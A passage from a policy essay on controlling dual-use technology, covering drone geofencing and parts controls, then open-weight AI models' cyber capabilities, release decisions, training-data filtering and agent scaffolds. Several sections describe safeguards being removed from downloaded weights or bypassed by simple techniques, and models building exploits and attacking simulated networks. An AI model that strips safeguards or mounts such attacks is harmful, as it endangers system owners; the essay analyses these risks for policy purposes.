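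On 13 January 2025 DJI removed the locks in the United States. It replaced its own map with the FAA's and turned the no-fly zones into warning zones, where the pilot sees an alert but can keep flying. DJI (2025) said the change fitted the aims of Remote ID. DJI had begun making the same change in Britain and several European Union countries a year earlier, according to Drone News Africa's *Latest DJI update ditches geofencing restrictions in the US* (2025).

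Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* notes that the locks had also applied to drones under 250 grams, which do not have to broadcast Remote ID when flown recreationally, so these drones can now enter restricted areas with neither control in place.

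DJI's reasoning has some merit, since a manufacturer's map can be wrong or out of date, and a lock can ground a fire service that has permission to fly. But Remote ID cannot replace a lock, because it doesn't prevent a flight and at best helps somebody find the pilot afterwards. Measuring what the locks achieved would require comparing intrusions before and after January 2025, allowing for the number of drones in the air. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

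The locks also depended on DJI. American law did not require them, and the company could remove them with a software update. They never affected drones that ran other software. ArduPilot, the free autopilot program, has a geofence too, but the owner draws the boundary and can delete it.

### Do the rules reach anyone dangerous?

Critics argue that these rules govern only people who would behave anyway. Somebody planning an attack can build a drone that broadcasts nothing, and the penalty for failing to register won't deter them. Hobbyists, however, have to pay for broadcast modules and give up some privacy.

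Justice Department officials told GAO that if lawful drones identify themselves, the FBI can separate them from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose. (Supporters of identifiers for AI agents make a similar argument.) How well this works depends on how many lawful operators comply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 drones fly near a stadium over a year, and 10 of them are hostile and do not identify themselves.

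| Lawful drones that broadcast | Lawful drones that are silent | Hostile drones that are silent | Chance that a silent drone is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 396 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 90% | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

At 60 percent compliance, the police would chase about 40 harmless drones for each hostile one, and at 99 percent they would chase only one. Almost all of the benefit comes from the last few percent of compliance, so the delays and the exemption for light drones matter more than they seem to. The police also need radar, cameras or other sensors to notice a drone that isn't broadcasting, since a Remote ID receiver can't pick it up. A careful attacker could also broadcast a false number to look ordinary.

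The rules work better against carelessness. Some pilots stray into restricted airspace without knowing it, and an officer can use Remote ID to find and warn them. Remote ID can also help after an incident if somebody recorded the signal, because a reply within 48 hours may then be soon enough. A registered number identifies the drone's owner, who may not have flown it, but it gives an investigator somewhere to start.

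### Radio approval as a way to control parts

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, controls an earlier step, because nearly every electronic product needs its authorisation before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and new models of listed equipment cannot get authorisation.

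Congress had required the FCC to list equipment from DJI and another Chinese company, Autel, by late December 2025 unless a security agency cleared it. In *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), dated 22 December, the FCC went much further and listed all foreign-made drones and their "critical components". The components include flight controllers, radios, navigation systems, cameras, batteries and motors, and any associated software.

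The government's two reasons were that a foreign state might use drones to gather data over American territory or disable them through software updates, and that the United States needed its own drone industry for wartime. Neither reason has much to do with an American who assembles a drone at home for a bad purpose, although the notice also mentioned cartels and terrorists.

In January, the FCC (2026) defined drone parts as components "designed and intended primarily" for drones. A general-purpose camera can therefore still be authorised even if it could be attached to a drone, but a camera made for drones cannot. The commission added that devices that did not need authorisation before still do not need it. This usually includes generic batteries, so the list does not directly restrict them. The same seems to apply to downloaded software. People can also keep using drones they own, and shops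 can keep selling models that the FCC had already authorised.

Exemptions soon followed.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | All new models of foreign-made drones and critical components lose access to authorisation |
| 7 January 2026 | Exemptions for products on the Pentagon's approved list and for products with mostly American content |
| June 2026 | Exemption for simple toy drones |
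| 21 July 2026 | January exemptions extended to January 2028; proposal to ban imports and sales of existing "military-grade" foreign models |
| 2 September 2026 | Public comments on the proposal close |

To count as American, a product must be made in the United States, and domestic components must account for more than 65 percent of its total component cost. That threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones* (2026). Other manufacturers can apply for individual approval if they submit a plan to move production to the United States. The plan must cover every critical component, including those that need no radio authorisation, such as batteries and motors, which gives the government some influence over those parts too.

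The toy exemption depends on a drone's features. Among other conditions, the FCC (2026) requires that a toy have no means of releasing a payload and no brushless motors, the efficient kind used in more capable drones. The July proposal takes the opposite approach and lists features with military value, such as thermal cameras, the ability to fly in swarms, and a weight of 55 pounds or more. Regulators will probably have the same trouble with both lists that CoCom's officials had with technical limits, because a buyer can add a thermal camera later.

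At least one company appears to have evaded the rules already. In July the FCC (2026) moved to revoke two authorisations from Odyssey Robot, which it accused of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. Applicants certify the origin of their own products, and the FCC requires no particular documents as proof. DJI has challenged the listing in court, according to *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026).

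By October the commission had also put foreign-made routers, power inverters and advanced robots on the list. *Covered List Roundup*, also by Wiley Rein, reports another rule against devices of any origin that contain certain chips or similar components from listed companies such as Huawei. The FCC had already used this rule to keep two products off the market. Wiley Rein notes that there is no central list of companies whose components are forbidden, so each manufacturer has to trace its own suppliers.

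The FCC credits its policy with bringing more than $4 billion of new investment to American drone and related companies. That figure doesn't show whether the policy improved safety, or how much of the money would have come anyway, since armed forces around the world were buying drones at the time.

### China's export rules and Western sanctions

China can restrict parts more effectively than the United States can, because it makes most of them. On 1 September 2023 it began to require export licences for certain drone engines, thermal cameras, lasers and radio equipment above set technical limits. It also placed temporary controls on some consumer drones, which it dropped a year later. Exporters may not knowingly supply unlisted civilian drones for military use either. The small electric motors in hobby drones were not on the 2023 list, but by late 2024 Western manufacturers were reporting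 that Chinese suppliers had begun to limit sales of motors, batteries and flight controllers.

The clearest case of damage came in October 2024, when China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and cut it off from its battery supplier. Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone and did not expect a new supplier until the following spring. A battery is among the least specialised parts of a drone, but it was a chokepoint for Skydio for several months because the company had designed its product around one particular battery and could not fit another without redesigning and testing. Someone building drones one at a time can use whatever battery is on sale. Controls on common parts may therefore hurt established manufacturers more than improvisers.

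The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan have tried to keep parts from Russia with a shared list of about 50 customs categories. The list covers goods that investigators have found in Russian weapons, with ordinary chips near the top. Because it uses customs categories, officers don't have to judge what each chip is for. But traders in third countries can buy the goods and send them on, and China offers substitutes for many of them, a problem known as foreign availability.

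The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of such battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below their level before the sanctions. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that between 2021 and 2024 the price of controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by about 87 percent on average, compared with about 9 percent for the same goods sold elsewhere. The sanctions seem to have worked more like a heavy tax than a ban, although the price figures cover many goods besides drone parts.

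### Ukraine as a test

Ukraine has assembled small drones from commercial parts on a larger scale than anyone had before. For 2024, Ukrainian officials reported more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by live video, and they planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Each cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian workshops made many of the frames and assembled the drones, but most of the motors, cameras, batteries and electronics came from China, directly or through traders. Russia used many of the same Chinese suppliers.

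DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but soldiers on both sides kept flying its drones, which volunteers and dealers bought elsewhere. In May 2025 President Zelensky said China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while Russia could still get them. China denied favouring either side. If Zelensky was right, a supplier's government can apply a control selectively, which is harder to counter than a general shortage.

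Ukraine planned to triple its purchases while China was tightening its rules, so the rules did not stop production. They may still have slowed it or made it more expensive. Complaints about prices and late deliveries came mostly from manufacturers and traders, but enormous wartime demand could also have caused these problems. A buyer can absorb even a steep rise in the price of one part, because the part is only a fraction of the drone's cost.

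Restrictions also encouraged substitution. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 drones that it described as made entirely from Ukrainian components. Such claims usually refer to finished parts. A motor wound in Ukraine still needs strong magnets, and China makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets. The dependence may therefore lie in magnets and battery cells, which have fewer suppliers than finished parts do. A ban on exporting them would also hit electric cars and wind turbines, which limits how freely China can use it.

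The Ukrainian evidence applies less to small groups. Ukraine and Russia have state budgets, friendly traders and thousands of engineers who can redesign a drone when a part becomes unavailable. A few people with little money could not set up a motor factory, but they would need only a handful of drones, which hobby shops could supply without anyone noticing a change in demand.

Software was the part whose supply nobody could restrict. ArduPilot guided the drones that attacked Russia's airfields in June 2025, and many first-person-view drones run Betaflight, a free program hobbyists developed for racing. Both contain years of work on keeping an unstable aircraft in the air, so a workshop can adapt a tested program instead of writing its own. ArduPilot's developers have pledged not to knowingly help anyone turn it into a weapon. They can refuse to answer questions or accept contributions, but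 its open-source licence lets people copy and change it for any purpose. Pilots still need weeks of practice to fly a first-person-view drone well, and Ukraine had to set up schools to train them.

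## Open-weight models: controls before and after release

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer refuse users, monitor what they do with downloaded copies, or fix weak safeguards in those copies. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards trained into the model.

Many honest users want that permanence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists among the benefits of open weights that a customer's data never has to go back to the developer, and that nobody can change or withdraw a model that a business depends on. The companies that lost access to Claude Fable 5 in the middle of their work in June 2026 could have kept using an open model.

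### A licence for closed weights only

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the dual-use list. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Finishing that many operations in three months would take about 32,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second.

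A company would have needed a licence to send these weights anywhere in the world. According to the National Law Review, officials would have applied a presumption of approval for a group of close allies and a presumption of refusal for everyone else.

The entry did not cover published weights, in keeping with the published-information exclusion. Its threshold could also rise, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains, because a closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. For example, if somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have needed no licence.

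This dealt with foreign availability quickly. Under the 1985 statute on ordinary goods, officials had 18 months to negotiate with other suppliers before they had to remove an item from the list. 4E091 would have loosened as soon as a single developer released a larger open model. An American company could also have avoided the licence by publishing its weights. The rule made sense only as protection against the theft or careless transfer abroad of models that their developers already wanted to keep private.

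Nobody found out how well the rule worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski note that no framework replaced the rule, although the underlying statute remained and the department relied on it for the June 2026 directive to Anthropic.

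### Chinese models in American and Chinese law

Washington cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, so American proposals have mostly concerned who may use one. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of AI technology from China, which might have made it a crime to download a Chinese model. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that June, would keep federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Neither had become law by the end of 2025, but the defence act that Congress passed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. *Red Lines* (June 2026), a report on Chinese AI and American national security, renewed the case for concern. It counts at least seven Chinese developers that release formidable systems with open weights.

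A ban on official use can protect government data from a model that might be unreliable or contain a hidden flaw. It does not stop an attacker from downloading the same model, and a ban on private downloads would be hard to enforce against anyone who kept the download secret.

China's government is better placed to act because it has authority over the companies that make the leading open models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and give open-source exports a simplified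 licence. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect.

Even a simplified licence lets an official block a release, or at least learn about it in advance. If the final rules require one for the first publication of a powerful model, China will have a control on open weights that the American rule of 2025 deliberately left out. The draft also leaves room for much lighter treatment. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could also withhold future versions from countries that treat Chinese open models as insurance against American restrictions. The copies those countries already have would keep working.

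### What the open models can do

Government tests by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in July 2026 found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking, but also showed how quickly open models were improving. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on 41 browser tasks, while GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, scored 24 percent. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that scores how far a model gets towards taking control of a target. Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any instructions on the target.

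The simulated attack on a company network had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best closed models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would probably be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas an ordinary criminal would have had to get past the closed models' safeguards. The practical difference between Kimi K3 and the closed models was therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

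Those results were soon out of date. The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 that August and later published its weights. In October, the research group Epoch AI gave the model security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases at about $1,000 each. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download, five months after the Commerce Department demanded a licence before any foreigner could use Mythos 5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither completed the hardest one.

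### How far open models trail

The gap between open and closed models is usually described as a lag, the time between the first closed model reaching a given level and the first open model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first equalled the open model's score on a general index to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out.

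Other evaluators use different tests and get different answers. Barry measured hacking ability for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2 on hacking and general ability.

| Source | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
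| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days at release, 177 days on 3 December 2026 |

For most of 2025, AISI measured open models as 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in hacking, so the gap seems to have narrowed before it settled. AISI gives a range for GLM-5.2 because the model matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the result on simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be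 a little shorter.

Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro differ because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. If open models were two months behind at each release and a new one came out every four months, the lag would range from two to six months and average four. The shortest figure matters most to defenders, because the ability first becomes downloadable on the day of release. All these estimates start from public releases, but laboratories often have a stronger model in private before then. Defenders gain from that extra time only if the laboratory lets them use the model.

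A lag in months does not measure whether an open model is good enough for a particular job. A commenter on LessWrong's *How far behind are open models* suggests that open models probably become useful at certain absolute levels of capability, however far ahead the best closed models are. The same should hold for misuse. A criminal breaking into a badly protected clinic does not need the best model, just as a missile designer could get enough bearings from a slower grinding machine.

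### What the lag is worth to defenders

The lag determines how much time defenders can gain from decisions about release. Suppose a closed model gains some hacking ability in January, and three other developers could publish open models with the same ability in June, July and October. By keeping its weights private, the first developer gives defenders the five months from January to June. If the June developer also withholds its model, defenders gain only one more month, because the July model still comes out. If the June and July developers both withhold theirs, defenders gain four more months, until October. One company can therefore delay open release only until the next company publishes, and with seven or more capable developers in China that delay may be short.

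Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable models reached attackers. The head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that restricted release is worthwhile. The count also does not show how many of the flaws an attacker would have found, or how many the owners repaired in time.

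After a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, ship it and get users to install it. Epoch AI's Firefox test shows what can happen after a fix ships but before users install it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures called "Black October" and reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. He reads the strain as a sign that the system was working, but it may equally be a sign that five months was too short for the people doing the patching.

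### Chips and the cost of training

The earliest place to control an open model is the supply of chips for training it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, where most of the leading open models now come from. Export controls suit chips far better than model files because chips are physical objects that few companies can make.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that the record since then shows the limits of this approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025 despite the restrictions. In December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or a sixth of the number needed to finish the 10^26 training run in three months. The size of the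 networks that escaped notice is unknown.

The restrictions have probably still put Chinese developers at some disadvantage. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing power and China about 15 percent, a fivefold difference. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced training grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of the leader's budget would need 15 to 28 months to reach the leader's current level of spending. If computing power were all that mattered, it would trail the leader by that long, but the measured lags are between two and seven months.

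This comparison is rough, because a country's computing power isn't all available to one company, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up much of the difference through methods such as more efficient training, use of published research and distillation of closed models. Nobody has separated the effect of chip controls from these other factors, so the controls may be keeping the lag at five months instead of two, or they may hardly matter.

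### Review before publication

A developer can also test a model and decide not to publish it. The test has to cover what the model could do after someone modifies it to cause harm, because the developer can't prevent such changes after release. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that this version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI treated the result as a reason to release the models.

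That reasoning is based on the marginal risk of a release, which is the danger it adds to what people can already download. It is sensible for any one decision, but small increases can accumulate over a series of them. If each developer accepts a model that is 5 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already out, ten releases raise the danger by 63 percent, although every reviewer found only a small increase. A fixed limit would prevent this, but it would also stop a careful developer, without protecting anyone, from publishing a model when a careless developer has already released an equally dangerous one.

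Governments can do the testing too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that an executive order in June 2026 set up a standing process for the US government to review advanced models before release. That process does not bind foreign developers. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, early enough to warn people before the planned release of the weights, but they had no power to delay it. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after that model's release.

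### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer lets a few people use the model first, or publishes smaller versions before larger ones. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February and the largest in November, and watched for misuse in between. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the largest version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. The staged release therefore kept a model of that size from the public for six months instead of nine.

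Another weakness appeared in 2023, when Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved and somebody posted them on a file-sharing network about a week later. A provider that vets the customers of a hosted model can close an account if access leaks, but once Meta had sent the weights, it relied on every recipient to keep them secret.

Z.ai avoided that risk with GLM-5.3 by keeping the weights to itself at first. It gave selected security companies two weeks to evaluate the model, then published the weights for anyone to use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

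Two weeks is enough to find some serious flaws with the new model but hardly enough to repair them everywhere. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. These systems run on the host's computers and do not come with the download. In tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past the remaining safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against Anthropic's own hosted models.

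A longer stage would give defenders more time. If Z.ai had waited three months before publishing the weights, defenders would have had up to three months with a model that attackers could not alter or run in private, provided that no competitor published an equal one first. Z.ai would also have lost customers to any competitor that published first, and developers who publish weights usually do so to win users quickly.

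### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Safeguards that developers add at the end of training leave the underlying knowledge in the model. Developers can also remove a subject from the training data to try to keep the model from learning it. Data removal is the only safeguard in this group that comes with the downloaded model and doesn't depend on the model refusing requests.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To filter the data, they used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then used a program to analyze the flagged documents more closely and select which to remove. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

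The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on the removed subject and equally well on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing material by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 3,000 books. The filtered models resisted this well, whereas safeguards that developers had added after training typically failed after less than a tenth as much text.

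*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a smaller effect. The researchers scored documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed the worst before training. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores in ordinary subjects barely changed.

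Both results call for caution. The *Deep Ignorance* models are tiny beside Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a larger model may infer some missing facts from what remains. Multiple-choice questions are also a poor measure of whether someone could carry out a task. The 300 million tokens came to less than a thousandth of the original training text, so the experiment does not show what a patient group with more text could achieve. *Deep Ignorance* also reports a more immediate limit, which is that its models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool.

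Filtering dangerous material out of training data works best when only a few laboratories have the material and keep it private, because the model can't then find it elsewhere. An agent can fetch documents that are easy to find online. In the GovAI experiment, an agent rebuilt a withheld collection of virus data from a public database over a weekend.

Filtering also suits virology better than hacking. A model can be a good general assistant without knowing how to enhance a virus, but finding security flaws takes much the same understanding of code as repairing them. A developer who removed everything useful to an attacker would have a model that is poor at programming, which is what many customers pay for. The recent open models alarmed governments mainly because of their hacking ability, where filtering helps least.

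### Hosting sites, distributors and liability

Most people get open models from a few large sites. The biggest, Hugging Face, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes. Such a site can refuse to list a model, require users to give a name before downloading, or record who downloaded what. Ordinary users rely on whichever site is convenient, as did people who downloaded Netscape's weaker browser in the 1990s. But an attacker needs only one copy, and anyone who has the file can share it. When the LLaMA weights leaked, Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it couldn't do the same with a file-sharing network because no one operates it.

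Removing a listing would still have some effect on altered models. Users publish many versions adapted for particular purposes, and a site that takes down a version built for fraud makes it harder for unskilled people to find, though this does not stop people who can make such a version themselves.

Commercial distributors have more power. Many customers pay a cloud company to run open models for them, partly because the largest models need expensive hardware. The cloud company can refuse service, monitor requests and add its own safeguards. A government with jurisdiction over the company can require it to do so.

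Any number of companies can offer the same weights, so a customer whom one company turns away can take the same request to another. Low prices also leave these companies little money for careful checks. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of one full attempt at its simulated network attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI itself ran the open models through other providers. Rules for distributors would probably still stop careless and unskilled users, and give the police records of some others.

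Liability works through the threat of having to pay. Gomes points to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, under which a company that modifies a model and puts it on the market can be liable for the harm it causes. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it mostly applies to businesses that build products on open weights. These businesses are also the most likely to have insurance, lawyers and a reason to test what they sell.

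It is harder to hold the original developer responsible. An injured person would have to show that the model made a difference to the crime, that the developer should have foreseen the crime, and that the court had jurisdiction over a company that might be in Beijing. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use the work for almost anything and disclaims liability for the results. A court need not apply that disclaimer to a third party who never agreed to it. Strict liability for developers could make publication too risky for any company with assets to lose. Its supporters may want that result, but anonymous publishers and companies abroad could still release models.

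Gomes objects to restriction more generally, arguing that it pushes people towards suppliers nobody can oversee and hurts countries that can't train their own models. The second claim is well supported. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the chips AI needs, so a free download may be the only affordable way to run a capable model without sending data abroad. The evidence for the first claim is thinner. Gomes cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used forbidden AI tools, but those were mostly public hosted services, and the staff used them to get their work done. Hackers who would move to an unregulated supplier are a different group, and many of them can already use whatever they like.

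### How far the comparison with encryption holds

Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights with the encryption software of the 1990s and draw the usual lesson that export controls struggle against anything people can copy at almost no cost. The comparison fits well at the moment of release, since PGP spread from one posting to an internet discussion group and a model's weights can spread from one upload. In both cases an export ban does little once the first copy is out, and American law restricts publication less than sale. Weights resemble speech less than source code does, because nobody can learn an idea by reading 2.8 trillion numbers, but a court could still protect their publication.

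Open-weight models and encryption software differ much more before release than after it. Philip Zimmermann wrote PGP without a large company behind him, using mathematics from published papers. To keep such software from being written, a government would have had to stop every other competent programmer as well. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and a staff that few companies can assemble, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about 90 percent of the relevant computing power is in two countries. There are few enough companies involved that officials could meet with all their heads at once.

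Models also become outdated faster than ciphers. A good cipher from the 1990s is still strong, so its publication settled for decades whether governments could keep strong encryption from spreading. A model falls behind within months, and its successor needs a new training run and a new decision to publish. A government that missed the last release therefore gets another chance at the next one, although the old model keeps its capabilities. This may be tolerable for hacking, because system owners repair the flaws that an old model can find, but knowledge of how to make a weapon does not become obsolete in the same way.

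People who think control is hopeless can answer that even a few makers are too many, because a single defector, whether one of the seven or more Chinese developers or an American company such as Amazon, could supply everyone. The makers compete with one another, and so do their governments. If only American companies held back, the best Chinese model would still be available, and on Raschka's figures it is about three months ahead of the best American open model. The cost of reaching a given level of capability also keeps falling, so a model that only a dozen companies can train this year may be within reach of many more in a few years.

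China's draft rules are interesting because Beijing could delay most of the leading open models at once if it decided that some abilities were too dangerous to publish, perhaps after criminals had used a Chinese model against Chinese targets. The United States could then delay its own companies' models without losing the market to a rival. The 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan on supercomputer sales is a precedent, but those governments were allies, and a buyer could not copy a supercomputer.

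## Agent scaffolds: know-how written down as software

A language model by itself only produces text. A scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, is software that turns some of that text into actions. Anyone with access to a model, hosted or downloaded, can write a scaffold for it or copy an existing one. A model's capabilities therefore depend partly on programs its developer may never have seen.

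### One cycle of an agent

Suppose the treasurer of a chess club asks an agent why the total in the club's accounts is wrong. The scaffold sends the model the question, general instructions and a list of tools, such as ones for opening files and running calculations. The model requests the accounts file. The scaffold opens it and sends the contents back, along with all the earlier messages. The model then replies that the treasurer typed one payment as text, so the spreadsheet's total didn't include it, and requests a new sum. The scaffold runs the calculation and returns the result. Once the model replies without requesting a tool, the scaffold shows the treasurer the answer and stops.

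A complete scaffold can be very short. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) gives one in 49 lines of Python, with a few sentences of instructions, one tool for running commands, and the loop. Longer scaffolds mostly add ways to handle problems, such as a command that never finishes, a file too long for the model to take in, or a model that stops before the work is done. Some also run several copies of a model, with one copy planning the work or checking what another has done.

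### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed tools, prompts, scaffolds and other additions made to a model after its main training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They tried to put these improvements on a single scale by defining the compute-equivalent gain as C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the model and C′ is what a model without the addition would have needed to perform equally well.

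One example is LATS, a scaffold that explores several possible next steps and continues from the most promising. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with basic prompting on a test of short programming problems. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about ten times as much computing to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. However, LATS took much more computing to run. It tried five candidates at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each candidate, which made up to 80 calls instead of one.

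Most of the additions in the review had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Any extra training typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. But Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other papers, which may have used tests that favoured the new method. They also warned that the measure works poorly for agents. A model without tools cannot browse the web no matter how long its developer trains it, so no value of C′ would match the agent. They suggested comparing scaffolds with one another instead.

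In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) divide improvements that do not come from a better base model into three main kinds. Inference gain comes from letting a model compute for longer on each problem. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and extra training for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from something the developer does not have, such as classified data or specialised equipment. LATS combined systems gain with inference gain. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that such gains weaken any policy that relies on testing a model before release, because the testers cannot anticipate everything that users will build around it.

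### One model under different scaffolds

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has since made the comparison that Davidson and colleagues wanted. It tested five models under four general scaffolds, and also tested Claude and GPT under their developers' own scaffolds. The tests included 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
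|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 57.1% | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 11.1 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 31.8% | 42.9% | 11.1 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 11.1% | 28.6% | 17.5 |
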